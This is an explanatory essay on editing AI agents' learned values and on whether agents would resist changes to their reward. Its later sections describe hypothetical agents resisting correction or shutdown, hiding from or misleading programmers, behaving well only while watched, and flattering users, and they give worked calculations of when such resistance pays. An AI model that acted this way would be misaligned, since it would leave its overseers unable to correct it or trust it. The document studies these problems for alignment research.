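Most patients also choose their treatment and want it to work. They keep coming back for injections and may avoid places where they would be tempted. Their cooperation could make a drug look more powerful than it is. The participants in the semaglutide trial had no plans to drink less, and the cats did not choose their treatment, so their results are a better guide to what a change in drive does without the recipient's cooperation.

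## Reading and editing the learned values directly

Programmers can open the file that holds an artificial agent's value function and change the numbers, without waiting for new experience to change them. No doctor can do this to a patient. But a trained network may contain millions of unlabeled numbers, so to know which ones to change, programmers would need either a value function with readable parts or a way to find particular values in an ordinary one.

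### One estimate for each reward

Reward code often adds up several rewards. In the game Lunar Lander, for example, an agent gets a reward for landing and penalties for crashing and for using its engines. An ordinary critic learns a single estimate of the total. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained critics that estimate each reward separately. The value of taking action a in situation s is then a weighted sum:

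Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + …

Each Q on the right estimates how much of one reward the agent will receive if it takes the action and then behaves as usual. The weights w come from the reward code and are separate from these estimates, so a programmer can change the weights without retraining.

Separate estimates also make some faults easier to find, because a single total could hide them. In Lunar Lander, the estimate for the landing reward stayed flat just before the reward arrived at the end of an episode. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it gives this reward, and the agent's observations don't change in the meantime. When the researchers told the agent how long it had been still, its estimates improved. The estimate for crashing also sometimes rose above zero, even though crashing only brings a penalty.

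MacGlashan and colleagues also measured each reward's influence, which is how much the agent's preferred action would change without that reward. A large reward has little influence if the agent will get it regardless of which action it takes. On an obstacle course for a two-legged robot, the penalty for falling had the most influence early in training, so some agents learned to stand still. When the researchers cut the penalty's weight to 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1, the agents walked further early on. But learning many estimates is harder than learning one, and the researchers' first version did worse than the standard algorithm and needed two changes to match it.

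Other methods split the value differently. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) divides it by time as well as by reward, so a programmer could see whether an agent expects to be helpful tomorrow or only next year. *VRAIL* (Kim, Jang and Han, 2025) approximates the value function with readable weights on features of the situation. In a simple taxi game, the weights showed that having the passenger on board had become a subgoal.

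Byrnes suggests using separate estimates to steer a brain-like AGI. One learned predictor would estimate how well a plan satisfies the AGI's curiosity, another how much it helps people, and so on. A short piece of readable code would combine them:

```
score = 1 * curiosity(plan) + 1 * helping(plan)
```

Suppose the AGI is choosing between two plans, P and Q.

| Plan | Curiosity | Helping | Score with equal weights | Score with helping doubled |
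|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Q | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

With equal weights, the AGI chooses P. If the programmer changes the second 1 in the code, which is the weight on helping, to a 2, the AGI immediately chooses Q without learning anything new. It switches when that weight passes 1.2.

The scores also show which drive makes a plan attractive, even if nobody understands the plan. A way of brainstorming might appeal to the AGI because it helps with proving theorems, which helps with fixing code, which helps people. The helping score could show that the appeal comes from helping people. Byrnes compares changing the weights to turning a car's steering wheel, and expects people will need the ability to change an AGI's deepest desires instantly. But he admits he has no good plan for using it.

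### What new weights leave unchanged

New weights change the critic's scores immediately, but a separate actor behaves as before until it has trained on those scores. *Unified Policy Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation* (2026) describes a design in which the actor and critics share one set of coefficients, so changing them affects both at once.

MacGlashan and colleagues warn that the estimates also assume the agent will keep behaving as it did before. Successor representations had the same weakness in the pantry example. If plan P is to spend the day in a library where the AGI has always read alone, the plan will score low for helping, even though the AGI could now choose to help visitors there.

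An estimate can also measure something other than what its name suggests. Suppose the helping predictor has learned to respond to gratitude, and a third plan, to flatter the user, scores 0 on curiosity and 0.75 on helping. This plan comes last when the weights are equal, but if the programmer doubles the weight on helping to make the AGI more helpful, the plan scores 1.5 and comes first, so the AGI flatters the user.

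Decomposing the critic would not have exposed the problem in CoinRun, where the only reward was for the coin. A programmer would have seen a single estimate labelled "coin", although it mostly tracked the end of the level. Byrnes calls this kind of readout "ersatz interpretability" because it answers only a fixed list of questions. He says deciding whether to trust the answers from a very powerful AGI is essentially the goal misgeneralization problem again.

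### Finding a goal in a trained network

Researchers can instead look for goals in a network not designed to be readable. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

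Mini, Turner and their colleagues first used three measures of distance to predict which goal the agent would pursue. In 5,000 mazes where it had to choose, their predictions of whether it would reach the cheese were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for always guessing "cheese". The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even when the walls made the route long.

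They then examined 128 channels halfway through the network, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 of them, the numbers were high wherever the cheese was. To test whether the agent used these 11 channels, the researchers replaced their contents with those from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the point of decision changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

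Changing one number out of 32,768 was often enough to send the agent to a new part of the maze, but it could not send the agent everywhere. Squares far from the usual route to the corner were harder targets. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in ways that Mini and colleagues had not found.

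These edits changed where the agent acted as if the cheese was. They didn't replace cheese as its goal or remove its tendency to go to the corner, and their effect lasted only while the researchers kept overriding the number.

Later work on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, found and changed agents' plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found patterns of activity that represented where an agent would move and push boxes. The researchers added these patterns to make the agent take a longer route, and also used them to encourage good moves in levels it normally failed. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) labels many of the channels in a Sokoban network by the moves they represent. Its authors hope that identifying a network's goal will eventually let people correct goal misgeneralization, but identifying the route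 an agent plans for a box is still far from identifying why it pushes the box.

Researchers can also study a critic by changing what it observes. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes a game in which agents collect materials and make tools. The critic had learned to use the agent's inventory as a sign of how far the episode had progressed. As with the shaped rewards for reaching a goal, a low value for a full inventory might mean only that little reward is left, not that the agent dislikes having tools.

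### Reading values in language models

A language model acting as an agent usually has no separate critic to inspect, so researchers train a probe, a simple formula that predicts something from the model's internal activity. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes could predict how good each possible action was. The three models they studied had to find a goal on a small grid with hidden obstacles and buy suitable products from a simulated online shop.

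On the grid, the model chose a worse action while the probe identified the best one in 34 to 58 per cent of situations, depending on the model. The model chose the best action while the probe missed it in less than 2 per cent. In the shop, these figures were 40 to 44 per cent and 8 to 13 per cent. In one typical failure, the model moved back and forth between two squares, even though its internal activity contained enough information to choose a better move.

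Luo and colleagues conclude that the models represented the values of actions without reliably using them. The probe may have computed some of those values itself, since the researchers trained it on the right answers and the models also stored an accurate map. But it chose well where a detour was necessary, so it wasn't simply picking the square nearest the goal. "Value" here means how useful an action is for a task the researchers set, so the probe doesn't show what else a model might be pursuing.

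The same caution applies to *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026), which reports a small set of "value neurons" that predict how well a model's reasoning will turn out, and "dopamine neurons" that predict the TD error at each step. Neurons that predict success do not by themselves show that the model values success.

What a developer finds inside a model also depends on when they look. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that a language model navigating a grid had a rough internal map of it, including the goal's position. As the model reasoned, its internal activity represented less of the map and more of its next move.

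A probe that reads a value well may be a poor guide to changing it. Suppose one unit in a network holds a noisy version of a value and determines the action, while another holds an accurate copy that nothing else uses. The best probe will read the copy, but changing the copy won't affect the action. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared directions, or particular combinations of units, in a model's internal activity. In all six main comparisons, and in 59 of 60 further ones about truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for detecting a concept was different from the best one for changing the model's behaviour.

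Luo and colleagues also found that pushing the models' activity along the probe's direction had weak, inconsistent effects. They got better results by recording how a model's activity changed when the actions' values really differed, for instance because an obstacle blocked a square, and then reproducing that change. In the shop, this raised one model's average reward from 0.36 to 0.45 out of 1.

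Permanent edits may also fail to change related values. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) notes that editing a fact stored in a model tends not to change the model's answers about what follows from it. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome might still give directions to it from Notre-Dame. If values behave similarly, a developer who lowers an agent's learned value for lying might leave its value for misleading half-truths unchanged.

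### Inserting a desire

Byrnes describes a way to insert a value that the agent never had. A brain-like AGI would first learn about the world, including what people mean by "human flourishing". Programmers would then find the activity that represents this concept and edit the value function to make it extremely desirable. After that, they would prevent most updates to the AGI's desires, which has the dangers of under-sculpting. Byrnes calls the plan mediocre and says he doesn't know whether it would lead to a good future.

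Byrnes compares editing a learned value to hearing someone you idolise say that the moon is wonderful. The listener begins to like moon posters and the idea of going there, and would hate to see the moon destroyed. He suggests that the value of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the values of its parts. For example, if the programmers set human flourishing to 10 and everything else to 0, and all the parts count equally, a thought with human flourishing as one of its two parts would have a value of about 5.

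| Thought | Value |
|---|---|
| Recharge my battery | 0 |
| Recharge my battery to help people flourish | (0 + 10) / 2 = 5 |
| Print posters about human flourishing | (0 + 10) / 2 = 5 |

The first row shows that an AGI with only one desire might be incompetent, because it would have to connect every small task to human flourishing before the task seemed worth doing. Byrnes would let useful steps gain some value of their own, but the AGI might then decide it cares more about those steps than about human flourishing. The last row shows that the inserted value can spread to things that merely involve the concept.

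Such edits can be crude. In 2024, Anthropic researchers amplified the activity for the Golden Gate Bridge in a Claude model, which then mentioned the bridge in almost every answer and claimed to be the bridge. This made the concept more active, whereas Byrnes proposes directly giving a concept a high value.

Programmers also have to find the right concept. If they look for activity that appears when someone in a video says "human flourishing", they may find the concept of a person saying those words. Byrnes would test the candidate by studying when it is active and what it connects to. Even this may fail for the concept "I am being helpful", because the programmers would need an example of the AGI being sincerely helpful, and an AGI that was only pretending would behave the same way.

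John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, makes a related proposal in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He suggests that a capable AI may contain a general-purpose search process that takes a goal and looks for ways to achieve it. If so, developers could do what he calls retargeting the search, which means finding where the network stores the goal and replacing it with a concept the AI has already learned. The maze experiment did something similar on a small scale, but changed only the target's location.

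Critics doubt that trained networks will contain such a neat, replaceable goal. Searching through enormous numbers of plans is inefficient, so training should favour shortcuts that suit one goal. The chess program Stockfish, for example, relies on rules for judging which positions are likely to win. Those rules would be of little use if its goal were to keep as many pawns as possible. The objection applies less to a brain-like AGI, because programmers would build its planner, but the AGI's learned shortcuts would still reflect its old desires.

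### When the concept changes

An inserted value can also stop matching the AGI's internal representations as the AGI keeps learning. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), the performance of probes that had worked on a language model fell almost to chance after 1,500 more training steps. The model still contained much of the information but represented it differently.

As a toy example of how this could affect a value, suppose the programmers assign a value of 10 to the direction that represents human flourishing. A concept's value is 10 times the cosine of the angle between its direction and the flourishing direction. The direction for "public approval" starts at a right angle to the flourishing direction, so the value of public approval starts at 0.

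| | Angle before | Value before | Angle after more learning | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human flourishing | 0° | 10 | 60° | 5 |
| Public approval | 90° | 0 | 30° | 8.7 |

The AGI would now care more about approval than flourishing, although nobody had changed its value function. Freezing the value function would not help, because the change is in the world model. If the programmers let the value function keep updating, it could follow the concept to its new position, but the reward function would also begin to replace the value they had inserted.

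Programmers could periodically find the concept again and move the value to match. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* restored its probes this way and recommends regular recalibration for any model that is still training. It also tried training a model to make its activity easier to reconstruct, but this erased information that even new probes could not recover.

Finding the concept again is harder if its meaning has changed. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives the example of an AI that learns about mass, then discovers special relativity and has to decide how its old concept applies under the new physics. It can become unclear in the same way how the concept of human flourishing applies, as with the unhappy fundamentalist, and Byrnes says his plan gives people no control over how the AGI would settle such cases.

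The AGI would have some reason to protect its concept of human flourishing. Byrnes argues that it would not trick itself into believing that hydrogen was human flourishing, because it would judge that plan by its current values and reject it. A reader replied that the AGI would protect mistaken concepts for the same reason. If it can't distinguish happiness from smiling, it will protect smiles, and it may see the correct concept as a threat to what it values.

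Byrnes is now much more pessimistic about choosing and installing an AGI's motivation than about adapting human social drives. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he calls the choice of reward function "by far our most important intervention point". He still has ideas for installing some goals, but thinks those goals would have to be simple concepts, concrete things, outcomes that people can check immediately, or people's feelings. He does not know how to install a goal such as doing what people would want if they knew more.

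## Would the agent resist an edit to its reward?

A rat can't stop researchers from spoiling its food, and the agent in the corridor can't resist an edit to its reward code because it has no representation of that code. A more capable planner might foresee an edit, evaluate it by its current values and try to prevent it, like Byrnes's hypothetical AGI that wanted to cure cancer.

### The argument from present values

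The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued at a conference in 2008 that an agent has a reason to protect its goals from change. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) imagines a machine that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. With that new goal, it would work against everything it had wanted before, so while it still loves books, it has a reason to prevent the change. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later used a human example in Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he expects that taking it would lead to more murders.

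Suppose an agent likes berries and expects to gather 10 of them over the rest of its working life. A programmer plans to make it like nuts instead. It would then gather 15 nuts, but only the 2 berries it happened to pass. The agent doesn't want nuts yet, so by its present values the edit would be a loss of 8 berries, and it would give up as many as 8 to prevent the edit. For example, hiding from the programmer might take up the time it needs to gather 3 berries. It would still end up with 7, which is better than 2.

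The agent would give up less to prevent an edit that was unlikely or came late. If it puts the chance of an edit at 25 per cent, preventing the edit is worth 2 berries. If it has already gathered 8 of its 10 berries, it has at most 2 left to lose.

The agent may be able to avoid an edit without hiding from its programmer. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that an agent may know its programmers meant to give it a different goal, which would give it an incentive to deceive them about its actual goal. If the agent gathers nuts whenever the programmer is watching, she may see no need for an edit.

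Omohundro allows a few exceptions. An agent that is short of memory might delete parts of its goals that it doesn't expect to use. An agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge and reveal this to its rivals to deter attacks. In both cases, the agent changes its goals to serve the goals it already has.

### When the argument applies

To deliberately resist an edit to its reward, an agent must know that the edit may happen, foresee how it would behave afterwards, care about the results and be able to do something about them. The inertia of fine-tuned language models can occur without any of these conditions.

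According to Arbital, an agent that pursues outcomes and understands how its own code affects the world will want to keep its goals. To succeed, it also needs some skill at self-modification, because it might change its goals by mistake if it rewrote itself clumsily.

How much an agent cares about the future depends partly on its discount factor. An agent that halves a berry's value for each day it has to wait would give up at most about 0.06 berries today to avoid losing 8 in a week.

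Byrnes thinks the argument applies mainly to desires about the distant future. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he imagines a man leading a years-long project to prevent nuclear war. Someone offers the man a drug that would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is. He refuses because the drug would make him lose interest in the project. Byrnes expects any AGI to have such desires, since an AI without them would be too ineffective to count as AGI.

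An agent might also learn to avoid correction without understanding what correction is. Hudson (2025) reports in *Corrigibility Transformation* that standard training produced agents that resisted correction even in very simple grid worlds. If interruptions happen often enough in training, an agent can learn by trial and error that they reduce its reward. Some language models have also acted in training to keep their existing preferences, according to research Hudson cites.

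### Which reward function judges the future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess program that finds a bug. Typing a certain command where it normally enters its moves would replace its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward. If the program evaluates the future with whatever reward function it will have then, this command is its best move. If it evaluates the future with its present reward function, it will leave the command alone, because its future self would have no reason to play well and would win fewer games.

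The result also depends on whether the agent predicts that an edit would change its behaviour. An agent that assumes it will keep acting as it does now sees no harm in an edit. Everitt and colleagues name both kinds of agent, which have different attitudes to an edit in the berry example.

| Agent | How it judges the future | Value of no edit | Value of the edit | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
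| Realistic | By its present reward, expecting to behave differently | 10 | 2 | Resists |
| Ignorant | By its present reward, expecting to behave the same | 10 | 10 | Doesn't care |
| Hedonistic | By the reward function it will have then | 10 | 15 | Wants the edit |

The hedonistic agent wants this edit only because nuts are plentiful. If it expected to gather just 6 nuts, it would resist too. It would most like a reward function that always gives the maximum, and it might then care only about surviving to enjoy it. The ignorant agent won't resist, but it might ruin its own goals by accident because it doesn't see that changing them would matter.

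Of the three agents, only the realistic one reliably pursues the goal its programmers gave it, so it is also the one that resists correction if that goal is wrong. It may even turn off the random exploration that could have corrected its mistakes, because exploring usually reduces its reward.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) work out what ideal agents would do in a grid world with rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The programmers want diamonds in the goal area, but they mistakenly wrote reward code that favours rocks. If the agent visits a user, the code changes to reward diamonds and penalise rocks. The agent can also step on special tiles that switch each reward between plus and minus one.

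An ordinary agent, which maximises whatever reward it will receive, sets the rewards for rocks and diamonds to plus one and collects both. An agent that judges outcomes by its current reward code, and expects the user to correct that code, avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that also judges by its current code but ignores the coming correction doesn't try to avoid the user, so it is corrected and then gathers diamonds, as the programmers intended.

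These predictions assume that the reward code has no other use to the agent. If other people could read the code, for instance, the agent might want to change the code to convince them that it would cooperate. Ignoring changes also has a drawback: the agent won't protect its reward code from accidents.

Some common learning methods may ignore changes even if nobody designed them to. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that Q-learning behaves as if it will always act optimally in the future. Suppose an agent can reach a berry worth 1 by walking past the programmer, who forces it to turn back half the time, or by taking a longer path worth 0.8. Sarsa learns from what the agent actually does next, so it estimates the value of the programmer's path at about 0.5, and the agent takes the longer one. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, which is still to keep going, so it estimates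 the value of the programmer's path at 1, and the agent keeps using it.

A brain-like AGI could probably use its world model to predict an edit to its reward. Programmers could in principle build a planner that excluded the predicted edit when comparing plans, but they would have to make sure that the agent's learned values excluded it too.

### What a brain-like agent would protect

A brain-like AGI judges its plans by its learned values, so it would have no direct reason to protect its reward code. It would care about the code mainly because further learning could change its values to fit the code.

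The CoinRun agent is rewarded for reaching the coin, but it has learned to run to the end of the level. If it could plan ahead and understood its own training, it would welcome an edit that rewarded reaching the end instead, because it would then keep its habit for good. It would resist a new penalty for reaching the end without the coin. It would also have a reason to resist if a programmer left the code alone and moved the coins, since it might then learn to want the coins. The agent could therefore oppose its current reward code as strongly as it opposed an edit.

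People sometimes do something like this. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes, for the same reason as the person who refused an addictive drug, which he calls "deliberate incomplete exploration". Unlike the agent that gave up on option B, he expects that cigarettes would be rewarding.

*Reward Function Design* also describes people who in effect edit their own reward function to match their values. A person who wants to stop drinking may take disulfiram, which makes them feel ill if they drink. Someone with an opioid addiction may take naltrexone, which blocks most of the drug's pleasure. Like most of the patients who received hormones or brain stimulation, these people want the change. They would presumably refuse a drug that made alcohol or opioids more enjoyable.

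An AGI might avoid experiences that would change its values. Its programmers may be glad of this if they like those values and the experiences would corrupt them, but if they have made a mistake, the agent may avoid the experiences that would correct it. Extra random exploration could help with a simple agent, but a capable one might make sure that the exploration never changed its values. Rewriting a program is also much easier than brain surgery, so an AGI that gained access to its own code could protect its values more directly than a person can, by setting their learning rate to zero.

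In either case, the programmers would find it harder to predict the agent's values from the code they wrote. If an AGI had rewritten its reward code, the file would still be readable, but it would describe what the AGI already wanted.

### People who welcome new desires

Byrnes calls the argument for goal preservation "real and important" but thinks people sometimes push it too far. People are suspicious of brainwashing, and some radical teenagers tell their friends to shoot them if they ever become conservative. But many people are happy that their desires change over the decades and feel they have grown wiser. Byrnes takes this as evidence that even intelligent, ambitious agents that understand themselves don't always try to keep their desires fixed.

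He also gives a cynical explanation, that people can't stop themselves from changing and so tell themselves the changes are good. It is hard to know how many people would press a button to keep their present desires. Many of the changes people welcome also serve something they already want. For example, someone who takes an opera course hoping to learn to enjoy it already wants broader tastes. This fits the argument from present values, and an AGI might similarly accept an edit that serves something it already wants.

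The berry agent resisted because it wanted only berries. An agent with other desires might weigh them against its wish for berries. Byrnes gives a deliberately simplified example of an AGI that rates each plan on how many paperclips it would lead to and on whether humans would remain in control, then combines the two ratings. With berries in place of paperclips, a scale from 0 to 10 and equal weights, it might compare these plans:

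| Plan | Berries | Humans remain in control | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the edit | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Hide from the programmer | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Talk the programmer out of the edit | 9 | 5 | 7 |

The agent's wish to keep humans in control stops it from hiding, but not from talking the programmer out of the edit, perhaps by misleading her, because it gives that plan a middling rating for human control. If she could lower that rating to 2, the plan's average would fall to 5.5 and the agent would accept the edit. But the rating comes from what the agent has learned "in control" means, so she can't set it directly in the reward code.

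The word "remain" also matters, because an AGI that only wanted humans to end up in control could take over, finish its project and then hand control back.

### Compensating the agent

Programmers could instead try to make the agent indifferent to the edit. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the slightest sign that it has turned against humanity. A very intelligent AI could prevent this by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. It would have no reason to do so if it didn't care whether the person used the detonator.

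Arbital's *Utility indifference* applies the idea to a switch that replaces one goal with another, which is similar to editing reward code. The AI should want to keep the switch working, but should not want to cause or prevent its use.

In the berry example, the programmer would compensate the agent with a reward worth 8 berries if she makes the edit. The agent then expects 2 + 8 = 10 with the edit and 10 without it.

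Soares and colleagues prove a similar result for a shutdown button. If the reward for shutting down is too low, an agent will give up some reward to keep people from pressing the button. If it is too high, the agent will give up some reward to get them to press it. Suppose the chance of an edit is 50 per cent, and the agent can lower it to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent. If the compensation for an edit is k berries, lowering the chance gains the agent 0.4 × (8 − k) berries on average, before subtracting any berries it gives up to do so.

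| Cost of the action | The agent tries to prevent the edit if k is below | The agent tries to cause the edit if k is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 berry | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.1 berries | 7.75 | 8.25 |
| Almost nothing | 8 | 8 |

A rough estimate of the compensation is good enough if the agent would lose a lot by interfering, but an agent that can change the programmer's mind with one sentence needs almost exactly the right amount. Too much compensation can be especially dangerous. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent with a large enough reward for shutting down might deliberately do harm so that people would press the shutdown button.

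*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes building agents that want to shut down. If such an agent escaped human control, it would shut down instead of harming people. The paper acknowledges that the agent might manipulate people into shutting it down, but argues that this problem is not so serious. The proposal is less useful to a programmer who wants to change the agent's values and keep it running.

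Even compensation that looks exact can fail if the programmer calculates it at the wrong moment. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a simple version that gives the agent the reward it would have expected once it had reached the point where people can press the button. Suppose the programmer has to call the agent in from the field, and the trip alone would cut its harvest from 10 berries to 6. If she compensates it only up to 6, it does better by ignoring the call and gathering all 10. To remove this incentive, she would have to give it the reward it would have earned by avoiding the edit altogether. The simple version also gives the agent no reason to pass its shutdown button on to any new agents it creates.

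An indifferent agent has no reason to keep the programmer's tools working either. If the cable to her computer broke and the agent would lose a tenth of a berry by fixing it, the agent wouldn't fix it. It might also start a dangerous machine that only an agent with its current reward would look after, leaving the machine untended after the edit. It has no reason to avoid this, because its total reward is the same as if no edit had happened.

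Compensation is even less reliable for a brain-like AGI. If the agent had never experienced an edit with compensation, its value function might still rate the edit at 2, and it would resist. If it had often received compensation, it might learn to enjoy edits for their own sake and start provoking them. The programmer would have to get both the number in the code and the learned value right.

### Building an agent that accepts correction

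Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. It must at least tolerate their attempts to change it or switch it off, and it must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the problem. It must also preserve people's ability to correct it, including when it modifies itself or builds other agents. Indifference mainly addresses the first requirement, that the agent tolerate attempts to change it or switch it off.

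Soares and colleagues argue that penalising deception and interference in the reward code is not enough, because an agent that still wants to avoid correction will look for methods that the penalties don't cover. If a toaster burns bread, they say, its designers should fix the heating element rather than add a refrigerator to compete with it. Omohundro expects a similar problem with machines that find it unpleasant to change their own code, since they could build other machines to do the work for them.

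*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gives the agent a reason to accept correction by making it uncertain about what people want. Suppose the agent thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to people and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −5. Going ahead without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 on average. If a person who knows whether the plan is good can switch the agent off, the bad outcome never happens and the average rises to 6, so the agent does better by leaving the switch alone.

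This depends on the person's judgement. If people stop good plans and allow bad ones 40 per cent of the time, leaving the switch alone is worth only 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 5 = 2.8, and the agent would do better to disable it. The agent must also already be trying to give people what they want, which is what the programmers hoped to achieve by editing its reward.

Uncertainty helps only with questions that the programmers left open. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that wants to maximise people's inner satisfaction but isn't sure what satisfies them. It would willingly find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is the goal. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent trying to learn what its user wants might forcibly interrogate that user, or ignore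 a correction that it judged uninformative.

Researchers still disagree about what to require of an agent. Soares and colleagues require that it never try to cause its own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops this rule, because an agent whose actions would lead to a catastrophe might be right to encourage people to stop it. It also applies the requirements only in specified circumstances, since an agent shouldn't necessarily respond to every request the same way.

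Hudson proposes a way to turn almost any reward function into one under which the agent accepts updates. The agent gets a setting that lets it refuse updates without penalty. The programmer bases the agent's reward for each action on the reward the agent predicts it would get under the original goal if it refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. The discount factor is 0, so the agent gains nothing by protecting later rewards.

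In one of Hudson's examples, an agent on its way to a target has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. It can first make a detour to press a button that blocks such requests. Suppose reaching the target gives a reward of 10, the detour reduces the reward by 1, the tile triggers a request half the time, and the bonus is 0.1.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Value under the new goal |
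|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target and refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight to the target and accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first and refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first and accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the agent refuses to shut down. If the programmer removed only the option to refuse, the agent would press the button. Under the new goal, it does best by going straight to the target and accepting any request.

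Hudson proves that this works for ideal agents whose original goal doesn't directly value keeping that goal, and the method also worked in grid worlds. But the new goal penalises interference only through what the agent loses by interfering, so an agent that could block requests without losing anything would face no penalty. Hudson therefore recommends making sure that the agent always loses at least a little by interfering with updates.

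The program can check exactly whether the agent has set itself to accept updates, which gives the bonus one advantage over a penalty for lying. But a brain-like AGI would still have to learn to value accepting updates. During training, it might accept hundreds of small edits that didn't change its main goals, and get the bonus each time. An edit that removed what it wanted most would be a new kind of situation, and its value function might rate that edit very differently.
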